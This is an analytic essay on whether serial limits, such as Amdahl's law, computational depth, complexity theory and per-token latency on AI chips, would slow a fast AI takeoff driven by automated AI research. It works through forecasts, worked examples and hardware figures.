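# Serial speed limits and the case for fast AI takeoff

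## The argument for fast takeoff and where time enters it

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. Forecasters disagree about how long it would last. A slow takeoff would take years or decades, and a fast one months or less. The case for a fast takeoff rests on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better. Critics doubt that this loop could run so quickly for several reasons. One is that some research steps have to happen one after another, and extra machines do not shorten such a sequence.

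### From Good to the software intelligence explosion

The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good expected that after the first one, later machines would "all be designed by ultra-intelligent machines", and that this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. In the central passage, which Vernor Vinge reproduced in *Technological Singularity*, Good did not specify how long one machine would need to produce the next.

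The length of the loop did come up in 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether an AI could improve itself very quickly, or "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange. Hanson argued that when people use tools to improve other tools, the whole set improves fastest if each cycle is short and the tools help each other a lot. He added that such bursts of improvement usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in history had changed the growth rate of the world economy. In the 1960s, Douglas Engelbart's team, which built the first computer mouse and an early hypertext system, had set out to make tools for making better tools, but it displaced almost nothing. In explaining that failure, Yudkowsky gave weight to "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes one of its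 own inputs.

Today's version of the argument focuses on software. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines what would happen if AI systems took over all AI research while the stock of chips stayed fixed. If progress then accelerated through better algorithms alone, that would be a software intelligence explosion. The argument leaves out chips because improving them takes longer. A company can put an improved AI system to work on research almost immediately, while better hardware requires years of manufacturing and construction (Chan, Winter and colleagues, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, 2026).

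People who build these systems take the prospect seriously. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, sees a more than 60% chance that an AI model will fully train its own successor by the end of 2028. Chan and colleagues cite figures showing that the share of Anthropic's research and development work done by AI systems with only broad human oversight rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% by August.

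### Four premises

The argument needs four things to be true.

1. Once AI systems can do AI research, they will be very numerous, very fast, or both.
2. More or faster researchers make AI software improve faster.
3. Better software yields still more researchers, or better ones, on the same chips.
4. Nothing keeps each turn of this loop from taking less time than the turn before.

Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips could supply a workforce equivalent to 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. They divide the roughly 10 trillion tokens the chips can generate each day (a token is the word or piece of a word that a language model produces at one step) by the 500,000 or so that models used in one set of research tasks. Those runs lasted up to eight hours, a human working day. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems will need no more computation than today's.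 Forethought describes a case in which the first fully automated researchers need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of expert thought. Ten million of them would then do the work of a few thousand people, at least until efficiency improves.

Whether a large workforce sets off an explosion depends on how fast research gets harder. Forethought illustrates this with a toy model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of the software, so that the same chips can then run two researchers. Suppose each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the last. The doublings then need 2 months, 3 months and 4.5 months, and progress fizzles. If each takes only 1.5 times as many papers, they need 2 months, 1.5 months, a little over 1.1 months and so on. The whole infinite series adds up to eight months. (Growth economists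 express the same contest between a growing workforce and harder problems as a single ratio, *r*.)

That eight-month limit depends on the easily overlooked premise that turns keep getting shorter. The series has a finite sum only because the doubling times shrink towards zero. If no doubling could take less than a month, the toy model would reach its third doubling after about four and a half months and then double once a month, for a gain of about a thousandfold in the first year. With a minimum of three months per doubling, the first year's gain would be sixteenfold. Neither case reaches infinity in a finite time, but most people would still call the first a fast takeoff. The length of the minimum therefore matters a good deal, as well as whether there is one.

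### Serial and parallel work

Suppose a loaf of bread needs an hour of mixing, two hours to rise and an hour in the oven. These steps are serial, because each must wait for the one before. Making fifty loaves side by side is parallel work. Latency is how long one result takes, here four hours. Throughput is how many results come out per unit of time, and it grows with every oven the bakery adds. Wall-clock time is the time that passes for the customer, who waits four hours for a fresh loaf whether the bakery has one oven or fifty.

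If the baker is trying to improve the recipe, and tastes each loaf before deciding what to change, five rounds take twenty hours. With fifty ovens, the baker can test fifty variants in a round and may need fewer rounds, perhaps two. The extra ovens then save time indirectly, by replacing some sequential rounds with parallel tests. The dispute over serial limits is mostly about how far AI research allows this substitution.

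The estimate of 20 million researchers is based on throughput, measured in tokens per day across a whole fleet of chips. The same total could come from a few million fast researchers or a far larger number of slow ones. If a task can't be divided, extra copies don't help, but a copy that thinks ten times faster finishes the thinking in a tenth of the time.

### Amdahl's law

Computer designers met this problem in the 1960s, when many of them hoped to overcome the limits of single computers by connecting several. Amdahl (1967), an IBM engineer, replied that about 40% of the instructions in real workloads were for managing data, and that this overhead appeared to be sequential. A dedicated machine might halve the figure but was very unlikely to cut it to a third. The overhead alone would therefore limit throughput to five to seven times the sequential rate. Amdahl concluded that effort on parallel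 processing was wasted unless sequential speed improved by nearly as much.

The original paper has no equations. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, gives the usual formula. Let *s* be the share of the running time that is serial and *p* the share that *N* processors can divide among themselves, with *s* + *p* = 1. Then

speedup = 1 / (*s* + *p*/*N*)

and as *N* grows without limit, the speedup approaches 1/*s*.

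Suppose a research cycle takes ten weeks. Eight go to thinking, coding and analysis, which AI can speed up without limit, and two go to an experiment that can't be sped up. If AI does the eight weeks' work ten times faster, the cycle takes 2.8 weeks, which is about 3.6 times faster than before. If AI does that work a hundred times faster, the cycle takes 2.08 weeks, which is 4.8 times faster. Even if the work took no time at all, the cycle would still take two weeks, so it can't become more than five times faster. By the same arithmetic, a cycle can become a hundred times faster only if the part that can't be sped up takes less than 1% of the original time.

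The dilution is already visible in AI companies. By the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that human code review became a new bottleneck as a result, and calls this a signature of Amdahl's law. The 2026 forum post *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI makes engineering work 1.6 times faster but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times faster, because engineering is one input among several. These drags may not last, since AI could take over work such as code review, but a two-week experiment would still take two weeks if AI ran it.

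Steve Newman used Amdahl's law to challenge *AI 2027*, a much-read forecast in which AI eventually makes AI research as much as 2,000 times faster. His *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025) objected that speedups of that size require almost every detail of the work to accelerate. The forecasters had already argued that AI might choose much better experiments, and so more than double the rate of progress even if carrying them out took half of researchers' time and got no faster. Newman later withdrew part of the objection in *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, after learning that the forecast's milestones require AI to excel at every research activity, including whichever one would otherwise hold up the rest. He still had doubts about things that better researchers do not automatically supply, such as computing power and outside data.

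One commenter asked Newman to imagine an AI company whose 300 researchers are mediocre and think a hundred times more slowly than real ones. The commenter argued that this company would surely fall far behind, so researchers who are much faster and better than today's should pull far ahead. Amdahl's formula shows that slowing researchers down can have a much larger effect than speeding them up. In the ten-week cycle, thinking a hundred times more slowly stretches the work to 802 weeks, about eighty times longer, while thinking a hundred times faster yields less than a fivefold gain because it saves only time spent thinking. The thought experiment is therefore good evidence about researchers who choose better experiments, but poor evidence about speed alone.

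Gustafson made the best-known reply to Amdahl. At Sandia National Laboratories, a machine with 1,024 processors ran three physics programs whose serial share was between 0.4% and 0.8%. Amdahl's formula predicts speedups of roughly 110 to 200 for these programs, but the measured speedups were between 1,016 and 1,021. They were higher because Gustafson's group fixed the running time and let the problem grow with the machine, as users do in practice, whereas Amdahl had assumed a problem of fixed size. An AI company could likewise use a huge workforce to get more out of each cycle. A cycle would still take two weeks, but it might deliver as much as ten did before, depending on how much useful work can be done in parallel between one result and the next.

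### Three limits on time, and a separate limit on chips

Three serial limits recur in the debate, and they affect different premises. Step time is the shortest time in which one serial step, such as producing one token, can finish. It limits how fast a single AI researcher can think, so it affects the premise that automated researchers will be fast. If step time is long, the argument has to rely mainly on how many researchers there are.

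Communication latency is the delay in moving data between chips. Large training runs use many thousands of chips, which must exchange results before the next update can begin. The delay therefore limits how short a run can become, however many chips developers use. This limit matters to the argument for fast takeoff, which assumes that the loop of AI improving AI can keep getting shorter.

The time that training runs and experiments take also bears on that premise, and on the claim that better software yields better researchers, because a more capable system can't do research until someone has trained it. Chan and colleagues write that some current frontier training runs take three months or more, and that direct evidence is lacking on how much such delays would slow progress.

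The number of steps that must happen in order underlies all three, because it determines how many times the delays occur. It is also the main reason to doubt that adding researchers always speeds up progress. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of engineers trying to raise a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could double it in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds.

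A shortage of chips and a shortage of time can both slow a laboratory, but in different ways. With too few chips, researchers cannot run all the experiments they would like. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* models one version of this problem with a standard economic formula for two inputs that can only partly replace each other. On one setting of the formula, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers using today's chips would speed up software progress only about thirtyfold. More chips would raise that limit, because it does not come from steps that must happen in order. In the bakery, a shortage of chips corresponds to a lack of ovens, and the time limit corresponds to the two hours the dough needs to rise. Trammell similarly argues that more computing power lets a laboratory run more streams of experiments at once, but that shortening any one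 stream takes a technological advance, such as faster chips.

It is easy to lose the distinction between a shortage of resources and a time limit. In its scenario of full recursive self-improvement, Anthropic expects the pace to depend entirely on the availability of computing power, or on how quickly AI systems discover more efficient algorithms. This leaves out any delay that neither more chips nor better algorithms would remove. Training runs can involve both kinds of limit. A developer can often finish a run sooner by using more chips or training a smaller model, so a three-month run partly reflects a choice about cost. Its length becomes a true time limit only when adding chips no longer shortens it.

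## Serial depth: computations that cannot be divided

Amdahl's formula splits a job into a part that many workers can share and a part that they can't. Most real projects are more complicated, because each step needs the results of some earlier steps and can run alongside others. Computer scientists describe such a job by its work, *W*, and its depth, *D*. Work is the total time of all the steps, or how long one worker would take. Depth is the total time of the longest chain of steps in which each step needs the one before.

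### Work and depth

Suppose *p* equally fast workers share the job. In one hour they can do at most *p* hours of work, so they need at least *W*/*p* hours. They also need at least *D* hours, because extra workers can't start a step before its inputs exist. The running time *T* is therefore at least the larger of these two numbers:

*T* ≥ max(*W*/*p*, *D*)

There is an upper limit too, provided that no worker stays idle while a step is ready to start. To see why, let each step take one hour. An hour in which everyone is busy uses up *p* hours of work, so there can be at most *W*/*p* such hours. If someone is idle, every step that was ready must already be under way, including the first step of the longest remaining chain. That chain then gets an hour shorter, which can happen at most *D* times. So

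*T* ≤ *W*/*p* + *D*

A project with a million hours of work and a depth of 1,000 hours would take one person 114 years without sleep. A hundred workers would need between 10,000 and 11,000 hours, and a thousand workers would need between 1,000 and 2,000. A million workers would still need at least 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, so going from a thousand workers to a million can at best halve the time.

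The ratio *W*/*D*, here 1,000, is roughly the number of workers that the project can keep busy. The 20 million researchers that Chan and colleagues estimate OpenAI's chips could supply would all be busy only if the work were at least 20 million times the depth. Workers who were ten times faster would cut the six weeks to four days. The bounds also make large teams look faster than they would be, since they assume that workers pass on results instantly and never have to explain anything to each other.

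Depth depends on the method as well as the task. Adding up 1,024 numbers one after another takes 1,023 additions in a row. Adding them in pairs, then adding the pair totals in pairs, and so on, still takes 1,023 additions but only ten rounds. If today's method for a task involves a long chain of steps, that may just be because nobody has looked for a shallower method.

### P, NC and inherently serial problems

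Complexity theorists, who classify problems by the resources needed to solve them, have long asked whether every problem has a shallow method. They start from P, the class of yes-or-no problems that one computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. The class NC contains the problems that parallel computers can solve in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of log *n*, using a number of processors polynomial in *n*. For an input of a million items, (log₂ *n*)² is only about 400.

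Every problem in NC is also in P, because a single machine can do all the processors' work in turn. Matrix inversion is in NC, but the standard textbook method is sequential, so mathematicians had to invent parallel ones. A problem in P but outside NC would be inherently serial, since no polynomial number of processors could solve it in polylogarithmic time. The most likely examples are the P-complete problems, because a fast parallel method for any one of them would yield one for every problem in P. A typical case is the circuit value problem, which asks what a given circuit of logic gates outputs for given inputs. The obvious method evaluates the gates in order, and nobody has found a general shortcut.

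Most researchers believe that NC and P differ, but as of early December 2026 the question is open. The date matters because AI systems are settling related questions quickly. On 24 November, the complexity theorist Aaronson (2026) reported in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic and OpenAI had each proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the conjecture that P and NP differ. That result doesn't separate NC from P. A 3 December post on the blog Computational Complexity (2026) still treats P versus NP as unresolved, and resolving it would not necessarily settle NC versus P either.

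Consensus in this field deserves less deference than it did a year ago. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), Aaronson recalls that colleagues were extremely confident that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which measures how fast the work grows with matrix size, was 2. OpenAI has now proved that it is 9/4. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture about how slow any method for solving a standard family of logic problems must be. So a proof that NC equals P would be surprising but hardly unthinkable. It might also have little practical effect. Voss (2026) reports in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* that Anthropic's new algorithm beats brute force only on problems with more than 10^10000 variables.

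### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

Liu, Preechakul and colleagues apply this theory to AI in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026. They argue that progress in reasoning, decision-making and predicting changing systems requires more steps in sequence, and that adding parallel computation is not enough.

Their definition uses a class called TC, which contains the same problems as NC. A problem is in TC if, for every input size *n*, a circuit of simple logic gates can solve it, with the number of gates growing no faster than a power of *n* and the number of layers no faster than a power of log *n*. There must also be an easy procedure for generating each circuit. Otherwise someone could use enormous computation to find a circuit and then count only the short time it takes to run. Liu and colleagues call a problem parallel if it is in TC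 and inherently serial if it is not. They assume that TC is smaller than P, which they describe in a web companion to the paper as "a belief, not a theorem".

Their simplest example is Rule 110, a pattern of black and white cells that grows row by row. A table of eight cases determines each cell's colour from the colours of three cells in the row above. Rule 110 can carry out any computation that an ordinary computer can, so a general shortcut for predicting it would also work for a vast range of other problems. Colliding bodies are similar. A formula gives the position of one ball bouncing in a box at any later time, but with many balls, each collision depends on earlier ones. Idealised billiard balls can also be arranged to act as a computer.

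The paper's other two examples are sequential decisions and mathematical questions. For decisions, Liu and colleagues constructed an artificial environment and proved that, if TC and P differ, any parallel decision rule sometimes earns an arbitrarily small fraction of the best reward. The argument about mathematics is looser. Solving a school word problem requires calculating quantities that depend on one another in order, which resembles a P-complete problem about arithmetic circuits. But a school problem has only a few steps, so a theorem about ever larger circuits puts no useful limit on it.

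### Why written reasoning adds depth

A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, passes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. A transformer with 96 layers performs 96 steps in sequence per token, however long the question is. Each layer can be very wide, but a network with a fixed number of layers and polynomial width can solve only problems in TC⁰, the part of TC that needs only constant depth.

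Liu and colleagues illustrate the limit with a task equivalent to finding the final order of five cards after a list of shuffles. Combining the shuffles in pairs takes about log₂ *n* rounds for a list of *n* shuffles, and complexity theorists suspect that no constant number of rounds is enough. A network with too few layers would in effect have to memorise the answer for every possible list. There are 120 ways to shuffle five cards, so there are about 6 × 10²⁰ possible lists of ten shuffles.

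In practice, a large model could easily do this particular task. Ten shuffles need only four rounds, and if a layer could handle one round, each additional layer would double the length of list the network could handle. The limit is much tighter for Rule 110, where the number of steps in the obvious method grows in proportion to the number of rows.

Chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before answering, lets the model perform more sequential steps than it has layers. Each new token becomes part of the input for the next pass, so the passes run in sequence. A 96-layer model that writes 32,768 tokens performs more than three million layer steps in sequence. With enough tokens, a transformer can in principle go beyond TC⁰ and solve any problem in P. Liu and colleagues point out that this does not settle whether a trained model uses the extra steps well.

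They also cite experiments in which longer reasoning beats a vote among many short answers, and others in which deep networks beat wide ones. For example, a network with eight layers of 256 units controlled a simulated humanoid better than one with four layers of 4,096 units. These experiments show that width is a poor substitute for depth inside a single AI system, but they are weaker evidence about a research organisation, whose members can each reason at length.

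Chain of thought removes a limit on what a model can work out, but it makes the model take longer, which is a drawback for the takeoff argument. The model has to generate each token before it can start the next, and running more copies doesn't speed this up.

### When many steps are not deep

Diffusion models, which generate most AI images, start from random noise and clean it up over many steps, each of which uses the result of the last. Liu and colleagues prove that these steps add little serial depth. If a diffusion model built on a TC⁰ network can solve a problem with high probability, even with infinitely many steps, then the problem is itself in TC⁰.

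The proof has two parts. The first uses an earlier theorem, which shows that the gap between the model's output after *T* steps and its ideal output shrinks roughly in proportion to *d*/*T*, where *d* is the dimension of the output. This bound doesn't depend on the length of the question, so for outputs of a fixed size, some fixed number of steps is accurate enough for questions of any length. Running a fixed-depth network a fixed number of times is still a fixed-depth computation. The second part removes the randomness. Liu and colleagues run many copies in parallel from different random starting points and take a majority vote. They show that some set of starting points gives the right answer for every question of a given length, although finding that set could take exponential time.

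The theorem requires outputs of fixed size and a network that has learned its cleaning-up task perfectly, so it doesn't cover every real diffusion model. Still, it fits other researchers' measurements. Image quality levels off at about 300 steps, diffusion language models do about as well with 32 steps as with 1,024, and developers can compress some image generators to between one and four steps without much loss.

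This result weakens arguments about serial limits that rely on how research is done today. A diffusion model may run hundreds of sequential steps when a handful would be enough. Similarly, the fact that a laboratory ran a hundred successive experiments before a discovery doesn't prove that the discovery required a hundred sequential steps.

### Buying off depth

Even when each choice depends on the last, a laboratory with enough machines can avoid waiting by testing every branch in advance and discarding the ones it doesn't need. Suppose an AI system's design involves ten successive choices with ten options each, and a round of tests shows which option is best given the choices already made. Settling one choice per round takes ten rounds of ten runs each. Finishing in a single round requires testing every combination, which takes 10 billion runs.

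| Choices settled per round | Rounds | Total runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 5 | 500 |
| 5 | 2 | 200,000 |
| 10 | 1 | 10,000,000,000 |

With ten options per choice, looking one choice further ahead makes each round ten times larger, so the number of runs grows exponentially while the time saved shrinks. Halving the time takes only five times as many runs, which could be worthwhile for a company with spare chips. Going from two rounds to one takes 50,000 times as many, and a laboratory that could do a billion runs would still need two rounds.

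Liu and colleagues consider guessing a whole sequence of events at random and checking all its steps in parallel. The checking is fast, but the expected number of guesses needed to find a consistent sequence still grows exponentially with the sequence's length.

Good judgement greatly reduces the number of runs needed, however. If an AI researcher could rule out eight of the ten options at every stage without ever discarding the best, testing all the remaining combinations would take 2¹⁰, or 1,024, runs instead of 10 billion. Such judgement is the most plausible way for a more capable workforce to substitute for time, and adding more copies doesn't provide it. Even so, a chain of a hundred choices with two remaining options each would need about 10³⁰ runs. Better judgement lets a laboratory cover more stages in one round, but some chains will always be too long.

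### From theory to takeoff

To establish a minimum duration for takeoff, a critic has to show that AI research contains long chains of slow steps that parallel work can't practically replace. Complexity theory makes it likely that such chains exist in computation generally, but it doesn't establish how long they are in AI research or how much time each step takes.

The term "inherently serial" is also weaker than it sounds. To find the colour of one Rule 110 cell in the thousandth row below the starting row, the direct method computes the triangle of cells that can influence it, exactly a million cells in a thousand rows. These are the same numbers as in the project above, so parallel processors can make this calculation up to a thousand times faster too. The remaining thousand steps would take a microsecond on a machine that performed a billion steps per second. A long chain of computation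 delays research only if its steps are slow. How long the slowest steps take, such as waiting for an experiment to finish, depends on hardware and methods, which the theory does not cover.

The theorems concern the hardest cases of a problem as its size grows without limit. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a parallel method may solve most practical cases, or give a close enough answer. Their companion paper uses the example of air in a room. Predicting where every particle will be in ten seconds is a serial problem, but predicting the temperature and pressure doesn't require following the particles. AI developers can often solve an easier problem in the same way. They don't need the best possible training method, only one that beats the current one, and a small trial may predict the result of a large run well enough to guide the next decision.

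Approximation doesn't always remove the need for serial computation. In a circuit, finding the depth of the deepest gate that outputs a 1 is P-complete, and so is estimating that depth to within any constant factor. Liu and colleagues based their artificial decision environment on this problem, so even roughly optimal decisions in it are inherently serial. They conjecture that such cases are fairly common in reinforcement learning, where AI systems learn by trial and error. But their proof covers only that environment, and nobody knows whether choosing research experiments is inherently serial in the same way.

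Better algorithms are the remaining way around the serial limit, and AI systems are now finding them quickly. OpenAI has shown how to compute the Fourier transform, a basic tool of signal processing, with fewer operations than the best method known since the 1960s. Aaronson also reports a faster method for finding the network with the lowest total weight that connects a set of points, and its main ideas came entirely from an AI model. These advances reduce the total number of operations, *W*, but don't necessarily reduce *D*. Matrix multiplication, for example, was already in NC before OpenAI found its exponent. OpenAI's proofs also set lower limits that nearly match the new methods for matrix multiplication and the Fourier transform, so AI can both find shortcuts and prove that none exists.

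The theory is least informative about how AI systems improve, which is the process that matters most for takeoff. Liu and colleagues looked for theorems on whether training is inherently serial, found none, and couldn't prove any themselves. They observe that a slow serial process can sometimes discover a policy that runs much faster. Similarly, once one AI system has worked through a long chain of steps to find a better algorithm, every copy can use it immediately, and only the next discovery needs a new chain.

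Liu and colleagues call for experiments that vary the mix of serial and parallel computation on real tasks. For AI research, such experiments would have to measure both how many rounds an improvement needs and how long each round takes, because ten thousand one-minute rounds take about a week, much less time than ten rounds of a week each.

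## Step time: how fast a single AI can think

The speed of a chain of research steps is limited by how long each step takes, and many of those steps consist of an AI system thinking. A language model thinks one token at a time, so the time per token determines how fast a single copy can reason.

### How a model produces a token

A language model handles text in two phases. During prefill it reads the prompt, and because the whole prompt already exists, the chips can process all its tokens in parallel. During decoding it writes its answer. Each pass through the network yields a probability for every possible next token, and the software has to pick a token before the next pass can begin. An AI doing research can therefore read a long paper almost at once, but has to write out its thoughts about it token by token.

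Each decoding pass involves reading, arithmetic and synchronisation. The chips first fetch the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, from memory. Many recent models use only some of their weights, called the active weights, for any one token. The chips then do about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each active weight. Large models run on many chips at once. Each chip usually computes only part of every layer's result, and the chips have to combine their parts before the next layer can start. *Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025), an NVIDIA study, assumes three such exchanges per layer. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) assumes four, or two in designs that run parts of a layer in parallel.

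A chip can do arithmetic on some weights while it fetches others, so only the slower of those two activities counts. Davies and colleagues add the synchronisation time on top:

time per token = max(reading time, arithmetic time) + synchronisation time

With few users, arithmetic uses little of the chips' capacity, at most 1% in the cases that Davies and colleagues modelled. Companies use the spare capacity by serving many requests together, so that the chips fetch each weight once and apply it to every request. By Erdil's formula, an NVIDIA H100 chip can serve about 300 requests at a time before arithmetic takes as long as fetching the weights. Serving requests together greatly raises throughput, but no single request finishes sooner.

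### A worked example

Suppose a model has 100 GB of active weights, spread over 64 chips that can each read 8 terabytes per second. That is the memory speed of NVIDIA's B200 chip, according to *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* (2026). Together the chips read 512 terabytes per second, so fetching the weights takes about 0.2 milliseconds. If the model has 100 layers with two exchanges each, and each exchange takes 2 microseconds, the 200 exchanges take 0.4 milliseconds. The total is 0.6 milliseconds per token, or about 1,700 tokens per second.

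The table shows what happens with other numbers of chips if the delay per exchange stays the same. A single chip needs no exchanges.

| Chips | Reading (ms) | Synchronising (ms) | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5 | 0 | 80 |
| 8 | 1.56 | 0.4 | 510 |
| 64 | 0.20 | 0.4 | 1,680 |
| 128 | 0.10 | 0.4 | 2,010 |
| 512 | 0.02 | 0.4 | 2,360 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.4 | 2,500 |

Going from one chip to 64 makes the model 21 times faster, but doubling the number again makes it only a fifth faster. This is Amdahl's law on the scale of a millisecond, since extra chips can't shorten the time spent on synchronisation. Halving the delay of each exchange between the 64 chips would speed up the model as much as adding an unlimited number of chips.

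The example overestimates the speed, partly because it leaves out the model's working memory of the text so far, which the chips also have to read for every token. Erdil calculates that Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion weights, has to read 36 GB of this memory per token when the text is 100,000 tokens long. In the example, that would cut the speed from about 1,700 tokens per second to 1,500.

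The 2-microsecond delay matters more. Davies and colleagues assume 1.5 microseconds for systems of more than 16 chips, based on the fastest links engineers have demonstrated. Erdil estimates about 24 microseconds for 64 H100 chips in eight machines, using figures from NVIDIA's communication software. With that delay, the model in the example would produce only about 200 tokens per second. Much of the difference comes from the overhead of starting each exchange and from passing data between machines, which better engineering can reduce.

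Davies and colleagues estimate that 128 chips with current memory could run Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at about 750 tokens per second. Memory with four times the bandwidth would roughly triple the speed of such systems. They conclude that developers would need smaller models, shorter texts or some way of producing several tokens at once to exceed 10,000. In *Serving Intelligence*, a later talk about the same research, Sankaralingam gives a higher estimate of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens per second for well-tuned systems of 128 chips, and says that reaching 50,000 would take new algorithms. The estimate for DeepSeek-V3 rose from about 660 in the paper to 2,400 in the talk, so these ceilings depend a good deal on modelling choices.

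### Trading throughput for speed

A company with a fixed number of chips can run many slow copies of a model or fewer fast ones. In 2022 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt analysed how quickly chips could complete one forward pass, the computation that produces a single token. He concluded that cutting total throughput by a factor of *k* would make each copy *k*² times faster.

Multiplying a table of weights by a batch of inputs is like filling a cube whose three sides are the table's rows, its columns and the requests in the batch. The cube's volume represents the arithmetic, and its faces represent the data that chips must read and send. Halving every side gives eight smaller cubes, each with an eighth of the arithmetic but a quarter of the data. If data movement is the bottleneck, eight times as many chips, each handling one small cube, finish in a quarter of the time. Using eight times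 the chips for a quarter of the time doubles the chip time per token, so a fourfold gain in speed only doubles the price.

On a fixed stock of chips, the number of copies running at once falls by a factor of *k*³. With *k* = 5, a company that had been running a million AI researchers would have 8,000, each 25 times faster, and together they would produce a fifth as many tokens. They could still get more research done if research suffers enough from being split among many workers. Speed can't be increased this way forever, because every exchange between chips has a minimum delay. Steinhardt acknowledged this delay but left it out of the calculation.

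Erdil put the delay back in. In a simplified version of the model, let *N* be the number of chips, *S* the number of exchanges per token, *t* the delay between neighbouring chips, and *R* the time one chip would need to read all the weights. Each exchange involves about √*N* chips, since the chips form a grid and combine their results along its rows or columns. Then

time per token = 2*St*(√*N* − 1) + *R*/*N*

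Adding chips shrinks the second term but increases the first, so beyond some number, adding more chips of the same kind slows the model down. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best number, (*R*/*St*)^(2/3). For Llama 3 70B on H100 chips, *S* is 320, *t* is about a microsecond and *R* is 42 milliseconds, which gives 26 chips and a top speed of 234 tokens per second.

When the best number of chips is large, the minimum time per token is close to 3(*St*)^(2/3)*R*^(1/3), so doubling the memory speed cuts the time by only about a fifth, while halving the delay between chips cuts it by more than a third. This helps explain why AI thinking speed has improved slowly on mainstream hardware. In Erdil's fuller model, the top speed of Llama 3 70B rises from 105 tokens per second on NVIDIA's V100 to 132 on its successor, the A100, and 152 on the H100.

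The fuller model accounts for limits on network bandwidth and for speculative decoding, which partly gets around the need to generate one token at a time. A small, fast model guesses the next several tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass. The large model keeps the guesses before the first one it rejects, and a correction step ensures that the text follows the same probabilities as if the large model had written it alone. If each guess has an 80% chance of acceptance, even unlimited guesses would yield an average of only five tokens per pass. In Erdil's estimates, the technique doubles the speed of Llama 3.1 405B from 35 to 71 tokens per second and costs 12% more per token. Speculative decoding reduces the number of passes by a constant factor, but they still have to happen in order.

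Even with speculative decoding, paying more buys much less speed in Erdil's results than under Steinhardt's rule. For five well-known models on H100 chips, top speeds range from 106 to 215 tokens per second, and the speeds at which a sensible company would sell the same models range from 61 to 128. Paying more could raise those commercial speeds to little more than double, whereas under Steinhardt's rule, twice the cost buys a fourfold gain and ten times the cost buys a hundredfold gain.

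The rule also fails for small changes. Erdil found that the market made sense if customers valued a token in proportion to roughly the cube of its speed. If companies choose the best speed on that basis, a further 1% of speed must raise their costs by about 3%. Making a model 10% faster would then raise the cost by a third, compared with 5% under Steinhardt's rule. Erdil accepts the geometry and agrees that the trade could continue indefinitely if there were no delays. In the model, the trade is favourable only where most of the time is spent moving data rather than waiting for it to arrive.

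Prices also suggest that extra speed costs more than it would under Steinhardt's rule. In February 2026 the software developer Willison (2026) reported that Anthropic was charging six times the normal price for a fast mode of Claude Opus 4.6, which was 2.5 times faster according to Cerebras' *Why the AI Race Shifted to Speed* (2026). The price rose roughly with the square of the speed, while under Steinhardt's rule the cost would rise with its square root, or by about 60%. Prices include profit, so this is only a rough check, but the gap is large.

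Gaining the last few percent of speed takes far more energy per token. Davies and colleagues estimate that slowing Llama 3 70B from 2,059 to 1,913 tokens per second would yield nearly 30 times as many tokens per watt, because the chips could then serve many more requests together. An AI company that wanted fast AI researchers would probably run them slightly below the maximum speed.

Model size also affects speed. As a rule of thumb, Erdil finds that the top speed of a model that uses all its weights for every token falls with the square root of its size, so a model four times as large runs at half the speed. If developers made AI researchers more capable mainly by making them bigger, each generation would think more slowly on the same hardware. A better algorithm that achieved the same ability with a hundredth of the weights would make each copy about ten times faster and allow many more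 copies. Counting only the number of researchers would leave out this gain in speed, which gives a software intelligence explosion some help.

### Speeds in 2026

As of August 2026, the fastest service announced for a leading model used gigantic chips to avoid much of the chip-to-chip delay. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) describes a version of GPT-5.6 Sol, then the company's most capable model, that produces up to 750 tokens per second. OpenAI says this is up to 14 times the standard speed, which implies a standard speed of about 54 tokens per second. OpenAI initially offered the fast version only to selected customers and tied wider access to growth in capacity.

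It runs on hardware from Cerebras, a company that makes each chip from a whole silicon wafer. Cerebras (2026) explains that each wafer holds 44 GB of memory right next to its 900,000 cores and can read it at 21 petabytes per second, more than 2,000 times as fast as a B200. The model doesn't fit on one wafer, so each wafer holds a group of complete layers, and the intermediate result for each token passes from one wafer to the next. Cerebras says the weights and numerical precision are the same as the standard version's.

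At that rate, reading even a terabyte of active weights would take about 0.05 milliseconds, but at 750 tokens per second each token takes 1.3 milliseconds. Reading weights therefore accounts for only a small part of the time, and faster memory alone would do little to speed up such a machine. The rest of the time presumably includes moving intermediate results within and between wafers.

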